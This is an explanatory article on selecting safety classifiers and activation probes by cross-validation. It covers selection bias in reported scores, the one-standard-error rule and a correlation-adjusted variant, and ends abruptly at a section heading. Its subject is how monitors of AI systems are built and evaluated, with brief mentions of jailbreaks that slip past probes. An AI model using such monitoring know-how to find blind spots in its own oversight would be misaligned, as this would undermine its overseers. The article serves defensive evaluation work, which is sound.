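# Choosing safety classifiers and probes by cross-validation: does the one-standard-error rule keep the reported score honest?

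## How a safety classifier is chosen by its held-out score

A safety classifier is a program that rates how likely a piece of text, or a record of an AI system's actions, is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside them to flag, for example, a request for help with a cyberattack or a harmful answer. Developers usually train many versions, score each on examples not used in its training, and keep the one that scores best. Some then publish that version's score as evidence that the classifier works.

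The same score is then used both to choose the classifier and to describe how good it is. The best of many scores tends to overstate the winner's performance. Statisticians have a more cautious way of choosing, the one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest version whose score is within one standard error of the best. Whether this also makes the published score trustworthy depends on how that score is produced.

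### Classifiers, probes and monitors

A harm classifier normally produces a number for each piece of content, and content whose number is above a threshold counts as harmful. The two main kinds are guard models and probes. A guard model is a separate language model, specialised for safety, that reads content and labels it safe or unsafe. A probe is a much smaller classifier trained on the internal activations of the language model it monitors. A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that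 probes need six orders of magnitude less computation than language models that do the same job.

A refusal probe instead predicts whether the model will decline the request. Models mostly refuse harmful requests, so refusal probes are easy to confuse with harm probes. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separated the two by token position in 15 models. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations carried a signal of harm that was largely independent of whether the model would refuse. At the last token of the fixed text that opens the model's reply, the signal followed the model's decision. Moving a probe by a few tokens can therefore change what it measures as well as how well it does so.

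A monitor is any such system running on live traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use "monitoring" for systems that run at deployment time and try to detect harmful requests. Their findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The choice of a probe also has to be made repeatedly, because each new model and each new area of harm needs its own, as Wu and Wei (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*.

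### From one probe to several hundred

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) is the running example here. Jiao and Anderson wanted to detect unsafe trajectories, where a trajectory is the record of messages and tool calls an AI agent produces during a task. They gathered 9,487 labelled trajectories from six benchmarks and trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 36 layers.

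The search varied three settings of the probe. The first was the layer it read, which could be any of 36. The second was the pooling method, which turns the activations of thousands of tokens into one list. There were three methods: take the last token's activations, average over all token positions, or put those two lists side by side. The third was the strength of the penalty, a term in the training procedure that keeps the weights small so that the probe does not fit accidents of its training data. The search covered six strengths, which gave 36 × 3 × 6 = 648 candidates, each a fully specified classifier. The threshold stayed at 0.5. Trying ten thresholds would have raised the count to 6,480.

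Numbers of this order are common because probes take little compute to train. A team can extract and store the activations once, then fit as many probes as it likes. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) describes a search over about 100 configurations per dataset, which would take too much compute for guard models with billions of parameters. Wu and Wei try five depths and eight penalties for most of their models, and choose again for each random draw of training data. Kramár and colleagues also vary the random starting point, which is hardly a design choice. They train each type of probe from 100 starting points and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. This reduced their weighted test error by a median of only 0.003, whereas replacing the plainest linear probe with the best architecture reduced it from 0.064 to 0.025.

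Rules of thumb don't determine which layer and token position to use either. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), no pairing of the two was best on every dataset, so teams compare different combinations.

### Held-out data and cross-validation

A classifier can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so a useful comparison requires other examples. Teams usually split their data into three sets. They use the training data to set the weights and the validation data to compare candidates. They leave the test data untouched until the choice is final, then score the chosen candidate on them once. Jiao and Anderson set aside 1,900 trajectories, a fifth of the total, as their test data.

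A single validation set takes examples away from training, and the ranking of candidates depends on which examples happen to be in it. K-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and validation, in different rounds. Suppose a team has ten prompts, five harmful and five benign, and uses five folds.

1. Divide the prompts into five folds of two, one harmful and one benign in each.
2. Set the first fold aside, train the candidate on the other eight prompts, and score the two that were left out.
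3. Do the same with each of the other folds. Every prompt now has one score, from a version of the candidate that never saw it.
4. Combine the ten scores into one number, the cross-validated score.
5. Repeat all this for every candidate on the same folds, choose one, and train it again on all ten prompts.

One candidate might produce these (invented) scores:

| Fold left out | Score of the harmful prompt | Score of the benign prompt |
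|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cross validation for model selection*, a primer written for ecologists, give the general formula. In slightly different notation, the cross-validated score of n prompts is

CV = (1/n) × [ s(y₁, f₋₁(x₁)) + … + s(yₙ, f₋ₙ(xₙ)) ],

where xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ its true label, f₋ᵢ the classifier trained without the fold that contains prompt i, and s the credit for a single prediction, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

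Leave-one-out cross-validation is K-fold cross-validation with K equal to n. With ten prompts, it takes ten rounds of training, each on nine prompts. Yates and colleagues recommend it wherever it is computationally feasible, because each training set is almost as large as the full one. A large search requires too much computation for it. Jiao and Anderson had 7,587 trajectories left after removing the test data, so leave-one-out would have required nearly five million fits for their 648 candidates. The four folds they used require 2,592 fits.

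Five folds are a common choice in this literature. Mishra and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose both layer and penalty. *TRACE* (2026) takes the layer with the highest mean accuracy over five folds and breaks ties in favour of the earlier layer. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept all 32 layers of a Llama model and also chose the earliest of the best-scoring layers. For their deception probe, layers 12 and 13 tied with perfect cross-validated scores. Near-ties also complicate the choice. McKenzie and colleagues built their probes on layer 31 of 80 after one round of cross-validation, but the curve they published from a later round peaks at layer 30.

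All of this assumes that a prompt left out of training is really new to the classifier. It isn't if another fold contains a paraphrase of it. The usual remedy is grouped folds, which keep related prompts in the same fold. Jiao and Anderson did this for trajectories that share a scenario and a user request.

### What the score measures

Accuracy is the share of prompts that the classifier labels correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, the candidate in the table misses the harmful prompt in fold 3 and raises a false alarm on the benign prompt in fold 4, so its accuracy is 8 out of 10.

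AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The table has 25 pairs of a harmful and a benign prompt. The benign prompt at 0.62 scores higher than the harmful ones at 0.44 and 0.58, and the other 23 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because different kinds of probe score prompts on different scales, so no single threshold is fair to all of them.

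The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator of a monitor cares about. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the classifier flags by mistake. The detection rate is the share of harmful prompts that score above a threshold set to keep the false-positive rate within a limit. With no false alarms allowed, the threshold in the example must be at least 0.62, and the candidate catches three of the five harmful prompts. With one false alarm allowed among the five benign prompts, the threshold can drop to 0.35 and the candidate catches all five harmful prompts, so a single benign prompt changes the detection rate from 60 to 100 per cent.

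A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate. McKenzie and colleagues' probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets, yet the best one detected only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Mishra and colleagues allowed a probe as many false alarms as the monitored model made by refusing benign requests. At that limit, the probe at the end of the template caught 44 per cent of harmful prompts, while the model refused 32 per cent.

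Jiao and Anderson use macro-F1. The F1 score of a class is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of class members the classifier correctly identifies, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of non-members it wrongly includes. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Of these measures, only accuracy is an average over single prompts. Each prompt contributes a 0 or a 1 that does not depend on the other prompts, provided the threshold was fixed beforehand. AUROC is an average over pairs, the detection rate depends on a threshold set by the benign prompts, and F1 is a ratio of totals. In the table, the mean accuracy across the five folds equals the overall accuracy, 0.80. But each fold contains only one pair, which is in the right order, so the mean AUROC across the folds is 1.00, while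 the pooled AUROC is 0.92. Pooling also compares scores from five separately trained versions of the candidate, whose scales may differ slightly. A team should state whether it computed the mean or the pooled AUROC. Under leave-one-out it has to pool, because a fold with one prompt contains no pair.

Uncertainty is also easier to estimate for an average over prompts, because the spread of the per-prompt values gives a standard error. For a measure such as F1, which isn't such an average, Yates and colleagues suggest repeating K-fold cross-validation with new splits and checking how much the result varies.

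### Three quantities behind one word

A "held-out" score can be the one used to choose a classifier, the one reported for it, or a forecast of how it will do on prompts in use. In Jiao and Anderson's work, macro-F1 on the validation folds peaked at 80.9 for layer 22, the layer they chose. They then trained the chosen probe on all the training and validation data, scored it once on the test data, and reported that score, 80.7. They also tested how such probes do on unfamiliar material, a stand-in for prompts in use, by repeating the process six times with one benchmark left out of both training and selection. The average score fell to 62.6.

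The first two figures differ by 0.2 points, well within the test score's margin of error of ±1.9 points. The gap may not be this small in other cases. The 18-point drop instead comes from differences between the left-out benchmark and the training data in their tasks and their definitions of "unsafe".

In some studies, the score used to choose a classifier is also the score reported. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) trains a refusal probe at every layer, compares them on one held-out split, and reports the best accuracy from that split. It rightly warns that this figure describes how readable refusal is across the layers and is not an unbiased estimate of how the chosen probe would generalise. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tunes the layer for each of several models and reports the results of the best-performing one. Testing the choice on separate data can usefully reveal that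 another option does better. McKenzie and colleagues chose one type of pooling because it had the highest AUROC on their development data, then found that another scored slightly higher on the test data.

Even a test score that is not biased by selection may differ from performance in use. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers for their deception probes using only training data, so that the choice could not bias the evaluation. The probes had a perfect cross-validated AUROC but reached at most 0.706 on a set of role-playing scenarios. Kramár and colleagues' simplest linear probe missed 14 per cent of attacks in short prompts and 99 per cent in very long ones.

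### What the one-standard-error rule can be expected to do

The one-standard-error rule concerns the first of these quantities. Ties are usually broken in favour of the simpler candidate, and the rule does the same for near-ties. A modified version from ecological statistics counts a narrower range of scores as near-ties, because candidates tend to fail on the same prompts. The question is whether a team that chooses this way can then report the chosen candidate's cross-validated score without adjusting it.

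The one-standard-error rule may not be enough to keep the reported score honest. Preferring a simpler candidate lowers the risk of choosing one that led by luck, and because its score is usually a little below the maximum, some of the inflation may disappear. But that score was still used to make the choice, and the rule doesn't measure how much inflation remains. The rule also can't help when folds share paraphrases or jailbreak templates, which can raise every candidate's score. The reported score has to come from prompts that weren't used in the choice, either in a test set that the team scores once or through nested cross-validation, which repeats the entire choice inside each round. How close that score comes to performance in use depends on how closely those prompts resemble real traffic. No published study appears to have tried the modified rule on safety classifiers, so the case for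 using it there rests on statistical reasoning and experiments in neighbouring fields.

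## How much choosing the best of many inflates its score

A candidate's cross-validated score differs from its true performance partly by luck, since the score depends on which prompts happen to be in the dataset. For a candidate fixed in advance, good and bad luck roughly cancel out over many possible datasets. But when the candidate is chosen for having the highest score, good luck helps it get chosen. Among ten equally good probes, for example, luck alone determines which one scores highest, so the winning score tends to overstate the probe's true performance.

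Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, calculate the probability that the lowest of K estimated error rates is too low. They assume that all K candidates have the same true error rate and that each estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high. The lowest estimate is too low unless all K estimates are too high, so the probability that it is too low is 1 − (1/2)^K, or 99.9 per cent for ten candidates. The calculation assumes that the estimates are independent, but estimates made on the same prompts tend to be too low or too high together. It also doesn't give the size of the error in the lowest estimate.

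The size of the error is the selection optimism: the expected amount by which the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true performance because that score helped to choose it. If Sⱼ is the score of candidate j, μⱼ its true performance, and c the candidate with the highest score, then

selection optimism = E[S_c − μ_c],

where E stands for the average over many possible datasets.

### Shared luck and private luck

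A dataset with many easy prompts raises every candidate's score and gives none of them an advantage. What decides the winner is the luck that candidates don't share. The simplest way to separate the two is to suppose that M candidates have the same true performance μ, that their scores have the same standard error s, and that any two scores have the same correlation r. Each score is then

Sⱼ = μ + s√r × Z₀ + s√(1 − r) × Zⱼ,

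where Z₀, Z₁, …, Z_M are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The Z₀ term is the shared luck and the Zⱼ term is the private luck. Their variances, s²r and s²(1 − r), add up to s², and two scores have only the shared part in common, so their correlation is r as required.

The shared luck averages zero and doesn't affect the ranking. The winner is the candidate with the largest Zⱼ. If t = s√(1 − r) is the size of the private luck and m is the expected maximum of M independent standard normal draws, then

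selection optimism = t × m.

| Candidates (M) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum (m) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 | about 3.0 |

The first few candidates add the most. Jiao and Anderson's 648 probes give an m of about 3.1, and ten thresholds for each of them would have raised it only to about 3.7. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use a formula that Blom published in 1960 to approximate m for any number of candidates:

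m ≈ Φ⁻¹((M − α) / (M − 2α + 1)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. They set α to 0.5 to be on the safe side, which gives 1.64 for ten candidates instead of 1.54. To check the approach, they fitted regression models with useless predictors to 100 data points and recorded how much the best model seemed to improve on a baseline. The average over 100 repetitions closely matched the theoretical curve, which rises quickly up to about ten candidates and then more slowly.

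### A worked example

Suppose a team tests ten probes on the same 1,000 independent prompts, and every probe has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. The standard error of each score is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the correlation between scores is 0.75, the part of the error that the probes don't share has a standard deviation of 0.95 × √0.25 = 0.47 points. The highest of ten independent normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best probe inflates its score by 0.47 × 1.54, or about 0.7 points. The winning probe will therefore score about 90.7 per cent on average, although its true accuracy is 90 per cent.

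A correlation of 0.75 is easier to picture as a count of disagreements. Each probe gets about 100 prompts wrong, and any two probes share 77 or 78 of those mistakes. This leaves about 45 prompts that only one of the two gets wrong, and only these can separate their scores. For equally accurate candidates, t = √(d / (2n)), where n is the number of prompts and d is the share on which two candidates disagree. Here t is √(0.045 / 2,000), or 0.47 points again. A team can calculate d directly from its validation results.

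The inflation grows when there are fewer prompts or when the candidates make more varied mistakes. The table gives the selection optimism in percentage points, with true accuracy fixed at 0.90.

| Prompts | Correlation | 2 candidates | 10 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.19 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 2.38 |
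| 100 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.31 | 3.76 |

The last row matters for safety data because harmful examples are often scarce. A detection rate depends mainly on the harmful prompts, so a set with 100 harmful and 10,000 benign prompts is closer to the last row than its total size suggests.

Real candidates differ in how good they are and in how strongly they correlate with each other. Probes on neighbouring layers, for example, probably make more similar mistakes than probes on distant ones. The formula still gives an upper limit if the team uses the lowest correlation between any two candidates. The chosen candidate can't have been luckier than the luckiest one, so differences in true performance can't push the inflation above this limit either.

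Although Jiao and Anderson searched many probes, the limit on inflation is modest because their validation set was large. If their score of about 81 were an accuracy, 7,587 independent trajectories would give a standard error of 0.45 points. Choosing among 648 equally good probes, with an assumed correlation of 0.75 between their scores, would then inflate the best score by about 0.7 points. This figure is rough because they used macro-F1 and some of their trajectories were related, but it is consistent with the 0.2-point gap they found between validation and test.

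### Picking a worse candidate and overstating the chosen one

Noise in the scores can make a team choose a worse candidate than it otherwise would, which McLatchie and Vehtari call over-fitting in selection. It can also make the chosen candidate look better than it is, which they call selection-induced bias.

With two candidates it is possible to calculate both. Let δ be the true gap between them and θ = t√2 the standard error of the difference between their scores. The selection optimism is θ × φ(δ/θ), where φ is the height of the bell curve, and the probability of choosing the worse candidate is Φ(−δ/θ), where Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. With t at 0.47 points, as in the example above:

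| True gap (points) | Overstatement (points) | Chance of choosing the worse candidate | Average performance lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | neither is worse | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 23% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.1% | 0.003 |

Choosing the top scorer inflates its score most when the candidates are equally good, although the team then loses nothing by its choice. When one candidate is clearly better, it would win on almost any set of prompts, so the team picks the right one and the selection doesn't inflate its score.

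McLatchie and Vehtari found a similar pattern in a simulation with up to 100 regression models, of which at most one contained a useful predictor. Choosing the model with the best cross-validated score barely reduced real performance. With 100 models, though, the chosen model's score was noticeably too high unless the useful predictor accounted for at least roughly 9 per cent of the variation in the outcome.

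Sometimes one model is so clearly the best choice that its score needs no correction. In *Cross-validating model selection*, Fox and Monette (2026) predicted whether married women had paid work, using a stepwise procedure to choose among seven predictors. It chose the same five whichever tenth of the data they left out. The estimated error rate was 33.1 per cent whether they cross-validated only the final model or the entire selection. When they chose among ten polynomial curves for predicting a car's fuel economy, including the selection in the cross-validation raised the estimated squared error from 18.9 to 19.1.

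A poor choice can do much more harm when a search has many settings to adjust. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two versions of one classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version used one width setting for all input features, and the flexible version used a separate width for each. The flexible version could match the simple one by setting all its widths equal, so its best possible performance was at least as good. But the simple version had significantly lower test error on most datasets, and the flexible one was significantly better on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better cross-validation result but a test error of 22.8 per cent, against 16.7 per cent for the simple version.

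Cawley and Talbot also observed this during a search, in which they tuned the flexible classifier step by step to reduce its cross-validated error on 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each. The cross-validated error kept falling throughout, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps because the later adjustments fitted chance patterns in the sample.

Cawley and Talbot measured the overstatement with the simple classifier, which had only two settings to tune. In one procedure, they chose the settings once on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with those settings fixed. In the other, they chose the settings again in each round, using only the training folds. The first procedure gave a lower error on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. The largest difference was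 on a breast cancer dataset. When they compared three kinds of classifier on that dataset without this bias, the error rates were within about 0.2 points of one another, so an overstatement of 1.19 points could easily have determined which classifier looked best.

The bias also differs between methods. Cawley and Talbot examined a common shortcut in which researchers tune a classifier on the first five of 100 random splits and use the median settings for all 100. On the heart disease data, the shortcut inflated one kind of classifier's score by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. A similar imbalance could arise in safety research if a team tries 100 settings for its own probe, runs a rival guard model only as supplied, and reports both scores on the validation data. Selection would then inflate only the probe's score.

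### Searching data that contain no signal

Selection optimism is clearest when the features carry no information about the class. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 such datasets, each with 40 samples (20 per class) and 6,000 random features, so no classifier could do better than 50 per cent error on new samples.

Varma and Simon tuned two kinds of classifier on each dataset. The first, shrunken centroids, assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average, and its one setting controls how far the class averages move towards each other. The second, a support vector machine, separates the classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, and has two settings. They chose the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, trained the classifier on all 40 samples, and tested it on 20,000 new ones.

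| | Shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-validated error of the winner | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Average error on new samples | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Datasets where the gap exceeded 20 points | 22.2% | 25.3% |

These results also show a weakness in the simple formula. If the 40 predictions were independent, an accuracy of 0.5 would have a standard error of 7.9 points, and an average inflation of 12.2 points would correspond to about ten uncorrelated candidates. Ten such candidates would produce a gap of over 20 points in only about 3 per cent of datasets, but Varma and Simon saw a gap that large in more than a fifth. In cross-validation, the predictions come from classifiers with overlapping training data, so their errors tend to be correlated. On small datasets, a standard error that ignores this correlation can be too small, and so can the estimate of selection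 optimism.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, took two real cancer datasets that record the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample, and shuffled the labels so that the genes had no connection to the diagnosis. They then compared 124 variants of ten common classification methods by five-fold cross-validation. Over 20 shuffles, the best variant had a median error of 31 per cent on the colon data and 41 per cent on the prostate data. Part of the colon result comes from unequal classes, since always answering "tumour" would give an error of 35 per cent. The prostate classes were almost equal in size, so the whole gap between 41 per cent and the expected error of roughly 50 per cent is due to selection.

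Trying fewer variants did not remove the bias. When Boulesteix and Strobl fixed the number of genes and the way of selecting them, the lowest median error was still 34 per cent for colon and 46 per cent for prostate. They attribute a large part of the bias to choosing among methods, and less to adjusting each method's settings. The equal-correlation model would predict this if different methods make less similar mistakes than variants of the same method.

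They also reran the search on the real labels with progressively smaller portions of the data, down to 60 per cent. Each classifier tends to get worse with less data, but the best of the 124 error rates stayed about the same, at 12 to 13 per cent for colon and 5 to 6 per cent for prostate. The error rates became noisier as the samples shrank, so chance lowered the best one by more, which offset the effect of poorer training. A team that looks only at its best validation score may therefore not notice that it has too little data.

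### Choosing features outside the folds

The inflation can be far larger when the search also chooses the classifier's features. With thousands of genes and a few dozen patients, some genes will match the diagnosis by chance. If researchers select those genes using all the patients before dividing the patients into folds, the diagnoses of the supposedly left-out patients have already influenced which genes the classifier uses.

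*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation in which each dataset had 20 random profiles of 6,000 genes, with ten profiles arbitrarily assigned to each class. A classifier should therefore get about ten profiles wrong. When the researchers selected genes before cross-validating, 90.2 per cent of the simulated datasets showed no errors. Without any cross-validation the figure was 98.2 per cent, so cross-validating after gene selection barely helped. When they selected the genes again in every round of cross-validation, without the left-out profile, the median was 11 errors.

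Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the same problem in published cancer data. In the colon dataset, with 62 tissue samples, a classifier with only three genes, selected outside the folds, had a leave-one-out error of 6.5 per cent. With gene selection inside the folds, the error was about 15 per cent even with more than seven genes. For a leukaemia dataset, moving selection inside the folds raised the error from zero to about 5 per cent. They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times. A classifier with 128 selected genes then had an average error close to zero with selection outside the folds, and between 40 and 45 per cent with selection inside them.

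The same mistake is easy to make with probes, since a layer of a language model can have thousands of activations. Suppose a team ranks them by how strongly they differ between harmful and benign prompts, keeps the top 50, and then cross-validates a probe on those 50. If the ranking used every prompt, the score has the same flaw as the scores in the gene studies. To avoid this, the team has to repeat the ranking in each round, using only that round's training prompts.

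*Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu, 2008) shows how the bias depends on the amount of selection. It uses 5,422 genes from 78 breast cancer patients to predict whether the cancer would spread within five years. This table gives some of its cross-validated error rates.

| Genes kept | Selected outside the folds | Selected inside the folds |
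|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 5,422 (all) | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With all the genes there was no selection, and the two error rates agreed. With 64 genes, selecting outside the folds understated the error rate by a factor of more than three. Selecting inside the folds corrects this, but then picking the number of genes with the lowest error makes the estimate too optimistic again. The 0.29 for eight genes was tied for the lowest of 14 error rates, so McLachlan and colleagues add a second layer of cross-validation to estimate the error of the rule they choose.

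## The one-standard-error rule and its ecological modification

When the top candidates have almost the same score, which one comes first is largely luck. In their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, Breiman, Friedman, Stone and Olshen proposed choosing the simplest of these top candidates. Their candidates were decision trees of different sizes, which classify an example by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with more questions can fit its training data more closely.

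According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), the rule was attractive because it made the choice of tree less unstable and found the simplest tree whose error was comparable to the lowest. The choice is often unstable when the scores form a plateau, because changing a few examples can then move the highest score from a small tree to a large one.

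### The original rule

With scores for which higher is better, the rule works like this:

1. Order the candidates from simplest to most complex.
2. Cross-validate every candidate on the same K folds and keep the score from each fold.
3. Find the candidate with the highest mean score, S_best.
4. Take the standard deviation of that candidate's K fold scores and divide it by √K. This is its standard error, SE_best.
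5. Choose the simplest candidate whose mean score is at least S_best − SE_best.

If A₁, …, A_K are the best candidate's fold scores, step 4 amounts to

SE_best = √[ ((A₁ − S_best)² + … + (A_K − S_best)²) / (K(K − 1)) ].

Some users instead base each candidate's band on its own standard error. In a message to the R mailing list, r.otasuke (2008) notes that page 80 of the 1984 book uses the standard error of the best-scoring tree, and adds that the two versions usually differ little.

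Suppose a team splits 500 prompts into five folds of 100 and trains the same probe with three penalty strengths. The strongest penalty gives the simplest probe because it constrains the weights the most. These accuracies are invented and given as percentages.

| Penalty | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 92 | 87 | 89 | 86 | 91 | 89.0 |
| Medium | 92 | 90 | 90 | 86 | 91 | 89.8 |
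| Weak | 93 | 88 | 91 | 86 | 92 | 90.0 |

The weak penalty has the highest mean, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Any probe that scores at least 88.7 is therefore within one standard error of that mean, and the rule selects the strong penalty.

### Allowing for shared errors

Comparing the folds one by one makes that choice look doubtful. The strong-penalty probe scores one or two points below the weak-penalty probe in four folds and ties it in the remaining fold. Both probes score low on fold 4 and high on fold 1, and this shared variation accounts for most of the 1.3 points, although it is irrelevant to which probe is better.

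Yates, Richards and Brook (2021), in *Parsimonious model selection using information theory*, introduced a modified rule that removes the shared part. It gives each candidate m its own band, the adjusted standard error:

adjusted SE_m = SE_best × √(1 − ρ_m),

where ρ_m is the correlation between the best candidate's score and candidate m's score. The modified rule chooses the simplest candidate whose score is within its own band of the best score. If two scores are independent, the band is the same as in the original rule. If they are perfectly correlated, it shrinks to zero.

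In the example, the fold scores of the strong-penalty probe have a correlation of 0.98 with the best candidate's, which gives a band of 0.2 points. The probe trails the best candidate by one point, so the modified rule rejects it. The medium-penalty probe has a correlation of 0.90 and a band of 0.4 points, and it trails by only 0.2 points, so the modified rule chooses it. The original rule chose the strong penalty, and the weak penalty had the highest score.

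In their later review, Yates and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of an outlier that every model predicts badly. For a safety team, this might be a jailbreak that none of its probes detects. Such a prompt makes each probe's score less certain, but not the comparison between probes. The original rule includes this shared uncertainty in its band, so the band is too wide and the rule tends to choose models that are too simple.

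They still want some band below the highest score, because choosing the highest-scoring model tends to select one that is too large. Adding a useless variable usually lowers performance only slightly compared with the noise in the scores, so the larger model often scores highest by luck. A model that is too small rarely does, because leaving out an important variable usually lowers performance by more than the noise.

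The adjusted standard error has the same formula as the private luck, t, in the previous section. For the ten probes in that section's example, the original band would be 0.95 points and the adjusted band would be 0.47 points.

A team should estimate the correlation from individual prompts where it can, because five pairs of fold scores give a very imprecise estimate. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.90 from five pairs has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99, so the medium penalty's band could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2 points. If the score is accuracy, the team can instead use 500 pairs of answers, each marked right or wrong.

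### The standard error of the difference

A more familiar way to compare two candidates is to calculate the standard error of the difference between their scores. If σ_best and σ_m are the standard errors of the two scores, it is

SE of the difference = √(σ_best² + σ_m² − 2ρ_m σ_best σ_m).

When the two standard errors are equal, this simplifies to √2 × σ_best × √(1 − ρ_m), which is √2 times the adjusted standard error. In the example, it is 0.3 points for the strong penalty and 0.6 for the medium one, so the choice is the same as under the modified rule. Yates and colleagues expect the two bands to agree often.

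In equation 9 of the review's 2022 preprint, Yates and colleagues omit the square root from the expanded line, which leaves a variance instead of a standard error. The published version restores the root, so it is the safer one to copy. The effect of the error depends on the units. For the medium penalty, the correct band is 0.0058 if accuracy is a fraction, but the formula without the root gives 0.000034, which would rule out almost every simpler candidate. In percentage points the two figures are 0.58 and 0.34, so the mistake would be easy to miss.

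The standard error of the difference also shows how strict each rule is. If the candidates' standard errors are equal, the modified rule allows a gap of 1/√2, or 0.71, standard errors of the difference, whatever the correlation. The original rule allows a gap of 1/√(2(1 − ρ)) standard errors of the difference, which is 0.71 at a correlation of zero, 1.41 at 0.75 and 3.16 at 0.95. The original rule therefore requires stronger evidence to keep the more complex candidate as the candidates become more alike, and probes on the same activations are often very alike.

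The next table applies this to two candidates and gives the probability that each method chooses the simpler one. The candidates' scores on 1,000 prompts have a correlation of 0.75, and each score has a standard error of 0.95 points.

| True lead of the complex candidate (points) | Highest score | Original rule | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 92% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 75% | 48% |
| 1 | 7% | 47% | 22% |
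| 2 | 0.1% | 6% | 1% |

If the extra complexity doesn't improve performance, the original rule is the best at avoiding it. If the complex candidate is really one point better, the original rule gives up that point almost half the time, and the modified rule about a fifth of the time. A team that wants the best detector loses some performance by using either rule, while a team that has reasons to prefer simple classifiers has to decide how much performance to give up for them.

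The theory does not require the band to be exactly one standard error. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares the choice to the 5 per cent level in significance testing, which is also a convention. A one-sided test at that level would use about 1.6 standard errors.

### Choosing predictors for animal droppings

The review by Yates and colleagues demonstrates the modified rule on animal droppings from coastal California. DNA tests had established which animal each sample came from, and the task was to tell the cat family from the dog family without DNA, using ten predictors: eight physical characteristics of the sample, its location, and its carbon-to-nitrogen ratio. Each predictor can be included or left out, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 logistic regression models. Logistic regression is also the usual method for training a linear probe, so the task resembles choosing a probe's features.

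They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Like F1, it isn't an average of per-sample scores, so they repeated ten-fold cross-validation 50 times with different random splits to get 50 MCC values for each model.

For each number of predictors, they took the model with the highest mean MCC and drew its adjusted standard error as an error bar. Under the modified rule, they then chose the smallest model whose error bar reached the best score, which had two predictors, the carbon–nitrogen ratio and the number of pieces. The best model with only the carbon–nitrogen ratio scored nearly as well, and they recommended considering it too. Two other methods in the review, lasso regression and a Bayesian method, kept only that one predictor.

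Yates and colleagues used the modified rule to choose the number of predictors, but they chose among the 45 possible pairs of the ten predictors by highest score. The rule therefore still allows selection by the maximum among equally simple models. When they repeated the choice of predictors inside nested cross-validation, where they also tuned the classification threshold, the average MCC was 0.25.

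### Whether repeated splits measure sampling error

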